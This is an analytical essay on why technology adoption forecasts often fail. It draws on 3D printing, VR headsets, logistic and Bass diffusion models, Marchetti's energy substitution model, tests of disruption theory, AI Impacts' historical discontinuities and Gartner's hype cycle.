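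But moulding can also improve, partly with the help of 3D printing. If a manufacturer can print a simple mould for $1,000 instead of paying $10,000 for a metal one, the break-even point in the original example falls from 2,200 parts to about 220. A printed mould wears out much sooner, but it only has to last for a few hundred parts to make moulding cheaper than printing the parts directly.

### Where printing took over

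3D printing has its greatest advantage over moulding when every part is different, because moulding requires a new mould for each one. Hearing aids that sit inside the ear are an almost perfect example. Technicians used to shape each shell by hand from an impression of the customer's ear. Manufacturers now scan the impression, adjust the shape on a computer and print the shell.

Richard D'Aveni, a business professor at Dartmouth, made the hearing-aid example famous in "The 3-D Printing Revolution" (Harvard Business Review, 2015). He wrote that the American hearing-aid industry converted completely to 3D printing in less than 500 days, and that no company that kept to the old methods survived. He used the example to argue that other industries were near a tipping point.

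He attributed the 500 days to one unnamed chief executive in the industry and did not say when the period began or ended. Academic histories describe a slower change. In *The non-disruptive emergence of an ecosystem for 3D Printing*, Sandström (2016) traces the industry's adoption of 3D printing from 1989 to 2008, with the first commercial shells appearing around 2000. In *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?*, Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta date the near-complete shift to about 2007. The 500 days may be right for one company, or for the last phase of adoption once the scanners and software worked, but the whole industry took roughly seven years.

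That is still fast, about the same as the switch from film to digital cameras, partly because a handful of manufacturers made most of the world's hearing aids and faced the same problem, so their thresholds were close together. Sandström found that the established manufacturers adopted printing and kept their positions, which is why the paper's title calls the change "non-disruptive". Production also did not move closer to customers, although many people expected 3D printing to have that effect. Freund and colleagues found that international trade in hearing aids increased.

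Clear dental aligners, which straighten teeth in small steps, also depend on printing. Align Technology, the largest maker, can produce about a million different aligners a day. For most of its history it has printed a mould of the teeth for each step and shaped a plastic sheet over it, rather than printing the aligner itself. Nobody could have made so many individual moulds cheaply by hand, so printing did not replace an older way of making the same thing.

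The best-known printed part in aerospace is the fuel nozzle tip in the LEAP jet engine, which is made by a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran. Printing turned about 20 pieces into one and cut the weight by 25%. GE had shipped 100,000 of these tips by 2021, far more than the 2,200 in the moulding example. Printing was better than conventional manufacturing at that volume because the conventional method required joining many small metal pieces, and because airlines will pay for a lighter, longer-lasting part.

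All three products are small and valuable for their size, and two have to fit one person's body. A forecaster who saw hearing aids switch to 3D printing in 2007 could reasonably have predicted the same for dental products, but that example gave much less reason to expect it for toys, furniture or car doors.

### Whether both are still in the slow phase

Defenders of both technologies say critics have mistaken a slow start for failure. John Ternus, Apple's new chief executive, says the Vision Pro is finding more users and is in its very earliest days, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Vision Pro has a bright future says Apple CEO Ternus* (2026). Electric cars are a reasonable precedent for this argument because they came back after several failures.

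Some of the recent fall in VR sales may also be temporary. Meta raised Quest prices in April 2026 because memory chips had become more expensive, and it had no new headset to sell. IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* found that shipments of display glasses rose 79.8% in the second quarter of 2026. This lifted combined shipments of glasses and headsets by 5.1%, even though mixed-reality headsets, which use cameras to show the wearer's surroundings, fell 22.3% and VR-only devices fell 37.6%. People who watch films on display glasses might later want VR in the same form.

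The case that mass adoption is only delayed is stronger for home 3D printers than for virtual reality. The research firm CONTEXT counted more than a million entry-level printers shipped in the first quarter of 2025. Current models are faster and much easier to use than those of 2013, and some cost about $200. But even if companies sold four million a year and each printer lasted five years, only about 1% of the world's households would own one.

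One way to test the defence is to compare 3D printing's growth with an S-curve. In the Fisher-Pry model, percentage growth barely slows while a technology's share is still tiny, and solar power grew this way. But growth in 3D printing revenue slowed to 11% in 2023 and about 9% in 2024, when printing's share of manufacturing was still around 0.1%. Either printing is improving more slowly than it used to, or the market it can win is much smaller than manufacturing as a whole. At 10% a year, revenue would not reach $230 billion, the bottom of McKinsey's range for 2025, until about 2049.

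VR fits the slow phase even less well, because a slow phase is still a period of growth and headset shipments have fallen since 2021. A redesigned headset could start a new adoption curve, as the lithium-ion battery did for electric cars, but sales of the old headsets would then be little help in predicting when the new one will take off.

Repeat use would be the best evidence that VR's widespread adoption is delayed rather than permanently limited. If half the people who buy a headset in 2027 still use it every week a year later, and later buyers use theirs as much as enthusiasts do, a lower price should bring in more lasting users. If use still fades within months, a price cut will mostly add buyers who soon stop using their headsets. Meta must have this information for every Quest, but it does not publish it regularly. Sales in a year without a new model or a large discount would also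 help, since they show whether owners recommend the product.

For 3D printing, the cost of a finished part at a stated volume, including labour, failed prints and cleaning up, is more useful evidence than a printer's price or speed. If the break-even point against moulding rose from 2,000 parts to 20,000 across many ordinary products, the optimists would have a strong case. Desktop Metal is one of the companies that tried to get there and failed. It was founded in 2015 to make metal printing cheap enough for mass production, was worth billions of dollars at its peak, and filed for bankruptcy in July 2025. One company's failure can have many causes, but in ten years too few customers with large orders chose its method over casting and machining.

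### How the forecasts turned out

The table also includes a 2014 forecast by the research firm Gartner and two forecasts by Wohlers Associates. Gartner expected sales of 3D printers to reach 2.3 million in 2018. Wohlers counted roughly 600,000 desktop models sold that year.

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Date | Size | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digi-Capital, 2015: VR and AR worth $150 billion by 2020 | No | Missed | Far too high; about $12 billion | Far too abrupt |
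| IDC, 2016: VR and AR worth over $162 billion by 2020 | No | Missed | Far too high; about $12 billion | Far too abrupt |
| Goldman Sachs, 2016: VR and AR worth $80 billion by 2025 | No | Missed | Far too high | Too abrupt |
| Zuckerberg, 2017: a billion people in VR | Not yet | No date | Under 50 million headsets shipped from 2020 to 2025 | Not predicted |
| IDC, June 2025: headset shipments up 87% in 2026 | No | Missed so far | Wrong direction for headsets | Predicted a jump that did not come |
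| The Economist, 2012: a third industrial revolution | Only for some products | No date | No figure | Cannot be scored |
| McKinsey, 2013: 3D printing worth $230 billion to $550 billion a year by 2025 | Almost certainly not | Missed | Far too high, though revenue is not the same measure | Too abrupt |
| Wohlers, 2013: industry revenue of $10.8 billion by 2021 | Yes | About two years too late | Too low; $15.2 billion | Not predicted |
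| Wohlers, 2014: industry revenue of $21 billion by 2020 | Not by then | At least three years too early | Too high; $12.8 billion | Too abrupt |
| Gartner, 2014: 2.3 million printers sold in 2018 | Not by then | Several years too early | About four times too high | Too abrupt |

Wohlers made its two forecasts a year apart, using the same kind of data. In between, industry revenue grew by more than a third and shares in printer companies soared. Wohlers nearly doubled its forecast and moved the target date a year earlier, which turned a forecast that was too low into one that was too high. The 2013 forecast required growth of about 19% a year from 2012, slightly less than the industry later achieved, while the 2014 forecast required more than 30% a year for seven years.

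## Why early growth does not show how far a technology will go

A product that will end up in a tenth of households can grow for years at almost the same rate as one that will reach all of them. Early sales therefore give little information about how many households will eventually adopt a product, though forecasters still often fit growth curves to them. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated technology trends and found that growth curves had remained popular over the previous decade.

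### Two curves with the same start

The equation of the logistic curve is

y = K / (1 + (K/y0 − 1) × e^(−rt))

Here y is the share of households that own the product after t years, y0 is the share at the start, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate while the share is still tiny. If r is 0.5, ownership at first rises by about 65% a year.

Suppose two products start at 0.1% of households with r = 0.5, but one has a ceiling of 10% and the other 100%. The last column of the table shows a third product, which also has a ceiling of 100% but grows slightly more slowly.

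| Year | Ceiling 10%, r = 0.5 | Ceiling 100%, r = 0.5 | Ceiling 100%, r = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| 4 | 0.69% | 0.73% | 0.68% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 3.6% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 12.9% | 10.8% |
| 14 | 9.2% | 52% | 45% |

After four years, the first two products are 0.04 percentage points apart. A survey of 2,000 households would have a margin of error of almost 0.4 points, and reducing that margin to the size of the gap would require about 170,000 households. After six years, the gap is 0.3 points, but a survey of 2,000 households would have a margin of about 0.6.

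Sales records are more exact than surveys, but a forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, r. The third product stays within 4% of the first through year six, so a small error in r can hide a tenfold difference in the ceiling. The difference is clear by year ten, when the product with the low ceiling has passed its midpoint.

Fisher and Pry's straight-line method assumes a ceiling of 100%, so it would greatly overestimate the first product's growth. A line through the product's shares at the start and in year six reaches 50% in about year 15, when the product would be in only 9.5% of households.

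### Why a good fit can give the wrong ceiling

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the way an S-curve, or sigmoid, slows down. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is r × (1 − y/K), where y is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when y is near zero. The damping term, in brackets, stays close to 1 while y is far below the ceiling, wherever the ceiling is. In year four of the example, it is 0.93 for the product with the low ceiling and 0.99 for the other, and the ceiling affects the growth rate only through that small difference.

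Sandberg and colleagues tested how well early data reveal a growth curve's ceiling, using simulated data with a true ceiling of 1. In each of 500 runs, they estimated the ceiling from five noisy points before the curve's midpoint. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when the researchers supplied it. This was an easy test because they considered only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value.

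Real adoption may not follow a logistic curve. Growth could stay exponential until a product reaches half its ceiling, then begin to slow. Even perfect data from the first half would then be consistent with any higher ceiling. Fitting a logistic curve to that data would still produce a ceiling, but the number would come from the choice of formula. After experiments with simulated data, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam warned in 1998 that a good fit is not enough to show which growth model is right (quoted by Sandberg and colleagues).

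Early adopters may also differ from everyone else. In one of Sandberg and colleagues' simulations, a disease spreads through a population in which 10% of people differ from the other 90% in immunity and incubation period. Two versions with quite different settings produced the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverged widely. Similarly, sales of VR headsets to gamers could not show whether office workers would wear one.

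When forecasters estimate the ceiling from the data, their usual error is to set it too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that curves fitted to early data tend to put the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used a related curve to predict that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have predicted an imminent peak many times since. World oil consumption rose to 103 million barrels a day in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Forecasters who assume that a new technology will take the whole market tend to set the ceiling too high.

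### The Bass model

Marketing researchers often use a model that Frank Bass published in 1969, which separates people who adopt a product on their own from people who imitate existing users. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, then

dF/dt = (1 − F) × (p + q × F)

The coefficient p measures how readily people buy without influence from others, and q measures how strongly existing owners influence others to buy. If p is zero, the result is a logistic curve with growth rate r equal to q. Total adoption levels off at m, the number of eventual buyers. Yearly sales peak after ln(q/p) / (p + q) years.

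Multiplying out the equation shows why early sales say little about m. If S people have bought so far, yearly sales are

p × m + (q − p) × S − (q/m) × S²

Sales at launch give only the product of p and m, so a small market of eager buyers can have the same launch sales as a large market of reluctant ones. The last term could distinguish them, but it is tiny while S is small. For example, one product might have a million eventual buyers, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, and another ten million, with p = 0.002 and q = 0.382. Both start by selling 20,000 a year. When each has 100,000 buyers, their yearly sales are 54,000 and about 57,600. When each has 500,000 buyers, they sell 110,000 and about 200,000 a year. The first product's sales peak after seven years and the second's after nearly fourteen.

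*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Bass-type models, gives more reason for optimism about forecasts made before sales peak. It cites a 2004 study by Venkatesan and colleagues that estimated a Bass-type model with a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates. Using only pre-peak sales, the algorithm gave unbiased estimates and did better than two alternatives. The survey also cites a 2011 study in which Bayesian methods, which combine new data with earlier knowledge, gave accurate estimates for environmentally friendly technologies from scarce early data.

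Despite these results, a forecast for a single product can still be far off, because an unbiased method is right only on average over many products. A better search also cannot show which of two curves is right when both fit the data equally well. Bayesian methods can favor one curve, but only by adding expert opinion or the history of similar products, so the estimated ceiling depends heavily on the reference class.

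### Marchetti's energy forecasts

In *Primary Energy Substitution Models*, Marchetti (1975), a physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, applied Fisher and Pry's model to the world's energy supply. He treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as products competing for one market. He described each source's rise with two constants and wrote that its destiny seemed "completely predetermined in the first childhood". He did not estimate a ceiling for any source. In his model, each one kept gaining market share until newer sources reduced its share.

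The logistic substitution model did very well on past data. Using American figures from the 1930s, Marchetti reproduced oil's share of US energy up to 1970 to within about 1%. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) examined about 300 cases and found a consistently good fit. Using only world data from 1900 to 1920, it came close to the energy shares of fifty years later, although gas was off by about 7 percentage points. Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that it was as though the energy system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock".

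The table compares their 1979 forecasts with the Energy Institute's figures for 2025.

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Date | Size | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal phases out relatively fast | No | Missed | 27.7% of supply in 2025 | Far too abrupt |
| Gas becomes dominant within 50 years | Not yet | Four years left | 25.1%, behind oil and coal | Too abrupt |
| Nuclear power reaches 6% in 2000 and keeps rising | Only the first part | Right for 2000 | 5.2% in 2025 | Missed the levelling off |
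| Solar, geothermal and fusion stay negligible for 50 years | Yes, so far | Right so far | Solar about 1.7% in 2025 | Missed how fast solar would grow |

The institute counts solar power by the electricity it produces but coal and gas by the heat in the fuel, which makes solar look smaller. The forecasts for coal and gas were wrong even allowing for this difference. China alone used more than half of the world's coal in 2025.

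Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, updated Marchetti's chart to 2017 and called the model "unquestionably no longer valid". His judgment carries some weight because he also forecasts with logistic curves. Coal and gas had begun to leave their predicted paths in the mid-1960s, before Marchetti published, and supporters of the method long expected them to return. Devezas (2008) found that the shares had instead been fairly flat since the mid-1980s. The historians Gross and Needham (2026), in *Toward a New Energy History*, say Marchetti's chart shows smooth transitions free from outside forces such as politics.

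Marchetti cautioned in a caption in the 1975 paper that the charts of future shares only illustrate the method and are not meant as predictions. But he drew firm conclusions from them in the text, including that the world had to "go nuclear or bust". Nuclear power had only about 1% of the market at the time. Marchetti and Nakicenovic admitted that this was too little to determine its later growth, so they based their estimate partly on official construction plans. Their estimate for 2000 was close to nuclear power's actual share, but that share then fell.

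### What early data can show

A technology's growth rate is the easiest thing to learn early, and it is often enough for a forecast a few years ahead. In an update with data up to 2020, *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2024) predicted that solar power would overtake wind after 2024. Solar did so in 2025, supplying 8.7% of the world's electricity compared with 8.4% for wind.

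Modis's forecasts for 2050 were much less stable. The first paper forecast that renewables other than hydropower would supply 5.4% of the world's energy that year, and the update raised this to 28%. Much of the change probably came from a revision of the statistics, which raised the starting share of renewables, so it is not a clean test of the curve.

Even the growth rate can change for reasons unrelated to the ceiling. Marchetti and Nakicenovic noticed that a new energy source often grows very fast until it has 2% or 3% of the market, then more slowly, because outside investors pay for the first stage. Growth can also pick up again after a pause, as it did in German solar power.

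Forecasters can also measure a cost trend early. For example, they had decades of data on falling solar panel prices before solar power supplied 1% of the world's electricity. To estimate a technology's maximum adoption from its cost trend, though, they need to know how many people would buy it at each price, and early buyers are a poor guide to that.

Repeat use is better evidence than sales of how widely a technology will eventually be used. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the Bass model in which some users stop using the product each year, at a rate μ. If p is small enough to ignore, the number of users grows at first at a rate of q − μ and eventually levels off at 1 − μ/q of the potential market.

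| Pull of existing users (q) | Rate of giving up (μ) | Early growth rate | Final share of potential market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33% |

Both products gain users equally fast at first, but a company that tracks how many people stop using each one could tell them apart within a year or so. It would still not know the size of the potential market.

### When an outside limit helps

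A forecaster may be able to estimate the ceiling, K, from the size of the market or the laws of physics instead of from the curve. Sandberg and colleagues agree that this can work. They discuss a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once growth has passed a third of the ceiling. They would trust it only if the ceiling came from independent evidence, and even then they might need to know whether the curve is symmetric.

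A known ceiling makes the timing much easier to predict. In the two-curve example, a forecaster who knows that the ceiling K is 10% and the growth rate r is between 0.49 and 0.51 can place the midpoint between 9.0 and 9.4 years after the start. If K could be anything from 10% to 100%, the midpoint could come as late as year 14.

Estimating how far a technology will go works best when it replaces an old method and everyone who used that method has the same reason to switch, as hearing-aid makers did with 3D printing. In the early 2000s, a forecaster had good grounds to expect printing to take nearly all of the market for hearing-aid shells, and knew how many shells were sold each year.

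For many products, the upper limit on adoption is too loose to show how far they will spread. No more than 100% of households can own a 3D printer, but the real ceiling could be 1% or 90%. A loose limit can still show when fast growth has to end. If 5% of households own a product and the number doubles every year, growth must slow within about four years.

A new technology can outsell the product it replaces, so the old product's peak sales can be too low a limit for a forecast. Digital camera shipments peaked at more than three times the peak for film cameras. A forecaster who expected digital cameras to replace film cameras completely without enlarging the market would have been right about their share but far too low on sales.

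Physical limits usually apply to a technology's performance rather than its adoption. An ordinary silicon solar cell cannot turn more than about 29% of sunlight into electricity. This limit rules out large further gains in efficiency from that design, but it does not determine how many panels people will buy.

Although the amount of oil in the ground is finite, the limit that mattered for American production was how much companies could extract at a profit, and it rose as drilling improved. Modis fitted a logistic curve to all the oil the United States had produced by conventional drilling. The curve was 85% complete, and its estimated ceiling had a margin of error of only 2.8%. But by the end of 2015, fracking, which releases oil from shale by injecting fluid at high pressure, was producing more oil than conventional wells. Modis fitted a second curve to fracking, with 30% of it complete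 and a margin of error of 30%, and predicted that total American output would fall to 2.9 billion barrels in 2025, or about 8 million a day. The Energy Institute puts it at 21.1 million a day including liquids from natural gas, and more than 13 million of that was crude oil.

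## What larger samples of technologies show

People remember Kodak partly because film sales collapsed so quickly. Few people tell stories about products that grew slowly for decades or vanished after a few years on the market. Larger samples can correct this bias, but only if their compilers did not also choose cases by outcome.

### The selection problem

Suppose a historian could list 1,000 new technologies, of which 50 eventually replaced an older product. These counts are invented:

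| | Slow start | Fast start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took over | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Did not take over | 800 | 150 | 950 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Every success on the list started slowly, but so did most of the failures. Of the 850 technologies that started slowly, 50 (5.9%) took over, compared with 5% of the whole list. Someone who studied only the successes would find a pattern with no exceptions, but it would be almost useless for judging the next technology.

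A slow start would be a useful sign of a coming takeover if it were rare among failures. If only 50 of the 950 failures had started slowly, half of all slow starters would have taken over. The 50 success stories would be the same however many failures had started slowly, so collecting more success stories cannot show how common slow starts are among failures. The same is true of other features of the Kodak story, such as experts dismissing the newcomer.

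### Disruption theory's own examples

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory of disruption in *How Useful is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* They used 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had given as examples in *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *The Innovator's Solution*. They surveyed and interviewed experts on each case, including historians and business professors, and did not mention disruption until the end of each conversation.

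They looked for four elements of the theory:

| Element | Cases with it | Share of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 | 69% |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 | 22% |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 | 61% |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

If the four elements were independent, four or five cases would have had all of them by chance. Seven cases had all four, which is not much more, so the counts are little evidence that the elements belong to a single process.

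The second element, which Christensen called overshoot, had the weakest support. When asked whether surgery had become better than patients needed before endoscopy arrived, one doctor replied, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?" Meatpacking also lacked the first element, since local butchers had used the same tools for decades. They lost to big slaughterhouses that could ship beef by rail.

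Incumbents did not flounder in 29 of the cases (38%), a high share for a list chosen to illustrate how incumbents lose. In these cases, some newcomers helped the older businesses and others served different customers.

King and Baatartogtokh also describe predictions that failed. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor expected ultrasound to disrupt other medical imaging, but X-ray tomography and magnetic resonance imaging improved so much that ultrasound stayed in specialised uses such as prenatal care. An earlier prediction failed in disk drives, the industry where the theory began. Christensen and Joseph Bower had warned that companies ignoring 1.8-inch drives would lose to newcomers. When Gary Marks, a marketing executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, disagreed, they replied that this was "exactly the mistake we warn against". By 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch drives, and the larger formats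 dominated.

In at least 30% of the cases, King and Baatartogtokh saw a simpler explanation for why newcomers won. A change such as the internet or a new highway system attracted many companies, most of them new. If 10 incumbents and 500 newcomers each have a 2% chance of success, about ten newcomers will succeed and probably no incumbent will. A historian who studied only the winners would then write about newcomers beating incumbents, even though each newcomer had the same odds as an incumbent and about 490 newcomers failed.

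### What the critics got right

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argued in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* that the test was too literal. He would leave out the 24 cases in which incumbents were not improving, because the theory was never about badly run companies. He would also ignore overshoot and count only harm from which a company does not recover.

Based on the published counts, incumbents floundered in at least 24 and at most 48 of the 53 remaining cases, or between 45% and 91%. Gans's stricter definition of failure would lower both figures. So the theory might do well or badly on this test, and only the results for individual cases could show which.

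Baatartogtokh replied that overshoot is essential because it explains why newcomers find an opening. That seems right. Without overshoot, the theory still implies that good companies can lose, but it is much less useful for predicting which ones will.

*Debating Disruptive Innovation*, printed in the same journal as the study, contains responses from Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman. Vázquez Sampere, of IE Business School, objected that the theory has more than four elements, but adding elements could only reduce the number of cases that have all of them. His complaint that the study used just 79 experts for 77 industries is stronger, because it means that most verdicts rest on one person's opinion. Random mistakes would not change the totals much, as King and Baatartogtokh point out, but a shared misunderstanding of "overshoot" could.

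Even if every expert was right, the study cannot show how often cheap, inferior newcomers beat incumbents. That would require a list of all such newcomers, including those that lost. Since Christensen and Raynor picked cases that seemed to fit, the true rate is probably below 62%.

### Looking for jumps in progress

AI Impacts studied a different kind of suddenness, discontinuities in the metrics of older technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends, though the count at the start of the article is 37. Ten events each produced a clear jump equal to more than a century of earlier progress, and five others produced clear jumps equal to 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events departed from their trends by at least ten years, but those trends were too short, noisy or irregular for the departures to mean much.

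The sizes below come mainly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated in 2020.

| Event | Metric | Size of jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
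| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

For a metric that had been growing by a steady percentage, the size of a jump in years is

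size of jump = ln(new value / old value) / r − years elapsed

where r is the earlier yearly growth in the logarithm of the metric.

The size of the jump to nuclear weapons depends heavily on the trend used to measure it. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight, which is growth of 0.14% a year. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At 0.14% a year, that improvement would have taken about 5,600 years, which is fairly close to AI Impacts' estimate. Extending a straight line through the same thousand years instead gives about three million years.

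The choice of metric matters just as much. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive power, so they may have caused no jump in cost-effectiveness. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was far faster than a ship for short messages, but slower for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

### How a range threshold produced two jumps

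By 1919, ocean liners held the record for crossing the Atlantic and had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. That year, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the record liner.

Aircraft speed had increased gradually before planes could cross the Atlantic. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first plane could reach about 30 miles an hour, which liners did not average across the Atlantic until about 1909. If that plane could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the shortest crossing was about 1,600 miles. Planes became faster over the next sixteen years, but the transatlantic speed record did not reflect those gains until planes had enough range to cross, so it then rose suddenly.

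Intercontinental missiles made an even larger jump, and physics required it. After its engine stops, a ballistic missile coasts like a thrown ball, so it has to be moving fast to travel far. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its average speed over the ground on the most efficient path is

speed = √(gravity × distance / 2)

For a range of 1,600 miles, this formula gives an average speed of about 7,000 knots. The previous record holder, a Lockheed Constellation in 1945, flew at 288 knots. Any ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic would therefore be more than twenty times as fast. The same formula gives about 2,400 knots for Germany's V-2 rocket in 1944, which had a range of about 200 miles. Rockets were already much faster than planes, but they could not yet cross the Atlantic.

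Grace points out that someone following both trends could have predicted the jump. This is about the strongest example for the slow-then-sudden argument, because the new technology was already ahead on the metric that mattered and was kept out of use by one measurable obstacle, which engineers were steadily overcoming. A forecaster could tell that the change would be abrupt, but still had to estimate when rockets would reach the necessary range.

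Nuclear weapons were a different kind of jump, with no long period of slow improvement to observe beforehand. Physicists discovered fission only seven years before the first bomb, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of fuel, so engineers could not start with a weak bomb and gradually improve it. The United States also spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project. Extending the trend in chemical explosives would not have helped predict the jump.

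### Why the count is not a frequency

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, clear discontinuity. But AI Impacts had asked for suggestions of sudden progress and picked metrics that seemed likely to show it, so it treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are. The limit is loose partly because some trends covered short periods, which could have hidden other jumps.

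The ten events are also less varied than they look, because four involve crossing the Atlantic, where a machine that can only get most of the way is useless. Discontinuities were also much more common in trends in product features, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the unclear ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22.

One reason may be that a determined builder can greatly improve one feature by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, sent shells about 25 miles up, when the previous known record was about one mile. But it fired a small payload, wore out its barrels and was too inaccurate to hit any target smaller than a city. It may have been possible to build such a gun years before anyone wanted one.

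A jump was often followed by faster progress. Growth changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those the change came with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, and it has clear exceptions. For example, the Egyptians built a pyramid more than twice as tall as Djoser's within about a century of his, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

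### The ship that was 400 years early, or 11

The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in those warships' size.

But the warships' growth was speeding up, and a hyperbola fits it better than an exponential curve. In its simplest form, a hyperbola is

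size = C / (T − t)

where t is the date, C is a constant and T is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. If T is twelve years away, size doubles in six years and grows fivefold in just under ten. Even a ship a hundred times as large would be less than twelve years early. On the hyperbola that AI Impacts fitted, with T in the late 1860s, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on how its size is measured. The warship trends, which had 17 discontinuities between them on the usual reading, then had none.

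The hyperbola describes the earlier data well, but a forecaster who used it in 1860 would have been badly wrong about the next decade. It implied ships of unlimited size by about 1870, but by many measures it took some forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

The ship was also a commercial failure. It never filled its cargo holds, and after years of losses its owners sold it to lay telegraph cables, including the successful one of 1866. It did not start a takeoff in giant ships, however large its discontinuity was.

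### Recovery after disappointment

Gartner's charts place new technologies on a "hype cycle", in which interest rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recovers as people find practical uses. Supporters of a disappointing technology can use the chart to argue that success comes next, much as defenders of virtual reality say it is still in its early days. Gerard, a system administrator who writes about cryptocurrency, objects that supporters have no evidence of a recovery while the technology is in the trough.

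Michael Mullany, an investor at Icon Ventures, reviewed Gartner's yearly hype cycle charts for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The first chart, from 1995, showed speech recognition as nearly mature, though it needed decades more work. Icon Ventures says Gartner's predictions held up "Not that well." Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow the cycle, and that people think it does because they remember the successes and recall old predictions as more accurate than they were.

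In 2024, The Economist extended Mullany's work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough never recover. If both figures apply to the same technologies, only about half enter the trough. Cloud computing and solar power grew without a trough, while railways and the internet fit the cycle well.

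Studies have produced conflicting results on whether technologies follow the hype cycle. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's databases for the pattern and found inconsistencies. But Kaivo-Oja (2020) examined 151 technologies and found that most went through all five stages before wide acceptance, according to *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025).

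The conflict is hard to resolve because expectations have no agreed unit, so someone must judge which stage a technology is in. Gartner's charts are also incomplete. Gerard notes that some technologies disappear from later editions, and that the smartphone first appeared in 2006 already recovering, without having had a peak. Anyone who counts only technologies that stay on the charts will miss many failures. Gartner (2026) still revises its placements, and its October chart for AI includes technologies it has moved. The Economist's 40% recovery rate is therefore only a rough guide, but it is much less encouraging than a curve on which every technology recovers.

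### How often old forecasts came true

Studies of old forecasts avoid some of these problems because the forecasters wrote before they knew what would happen. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with later events and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Expertise in the subject made no difference, and general technical expertise helped slightly at best. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change.

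In a study of more recent forecasts, Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes and found that only the forecasting method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports that about 38% to 39% of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those for longer periods.

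An earlier study for the US Defense Department reached similar conclusions about forecasting method and time horizon, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The two studies are not independent, because Carie Mullins prepared the earlier one and also worked on the one by Fye and colleagues.

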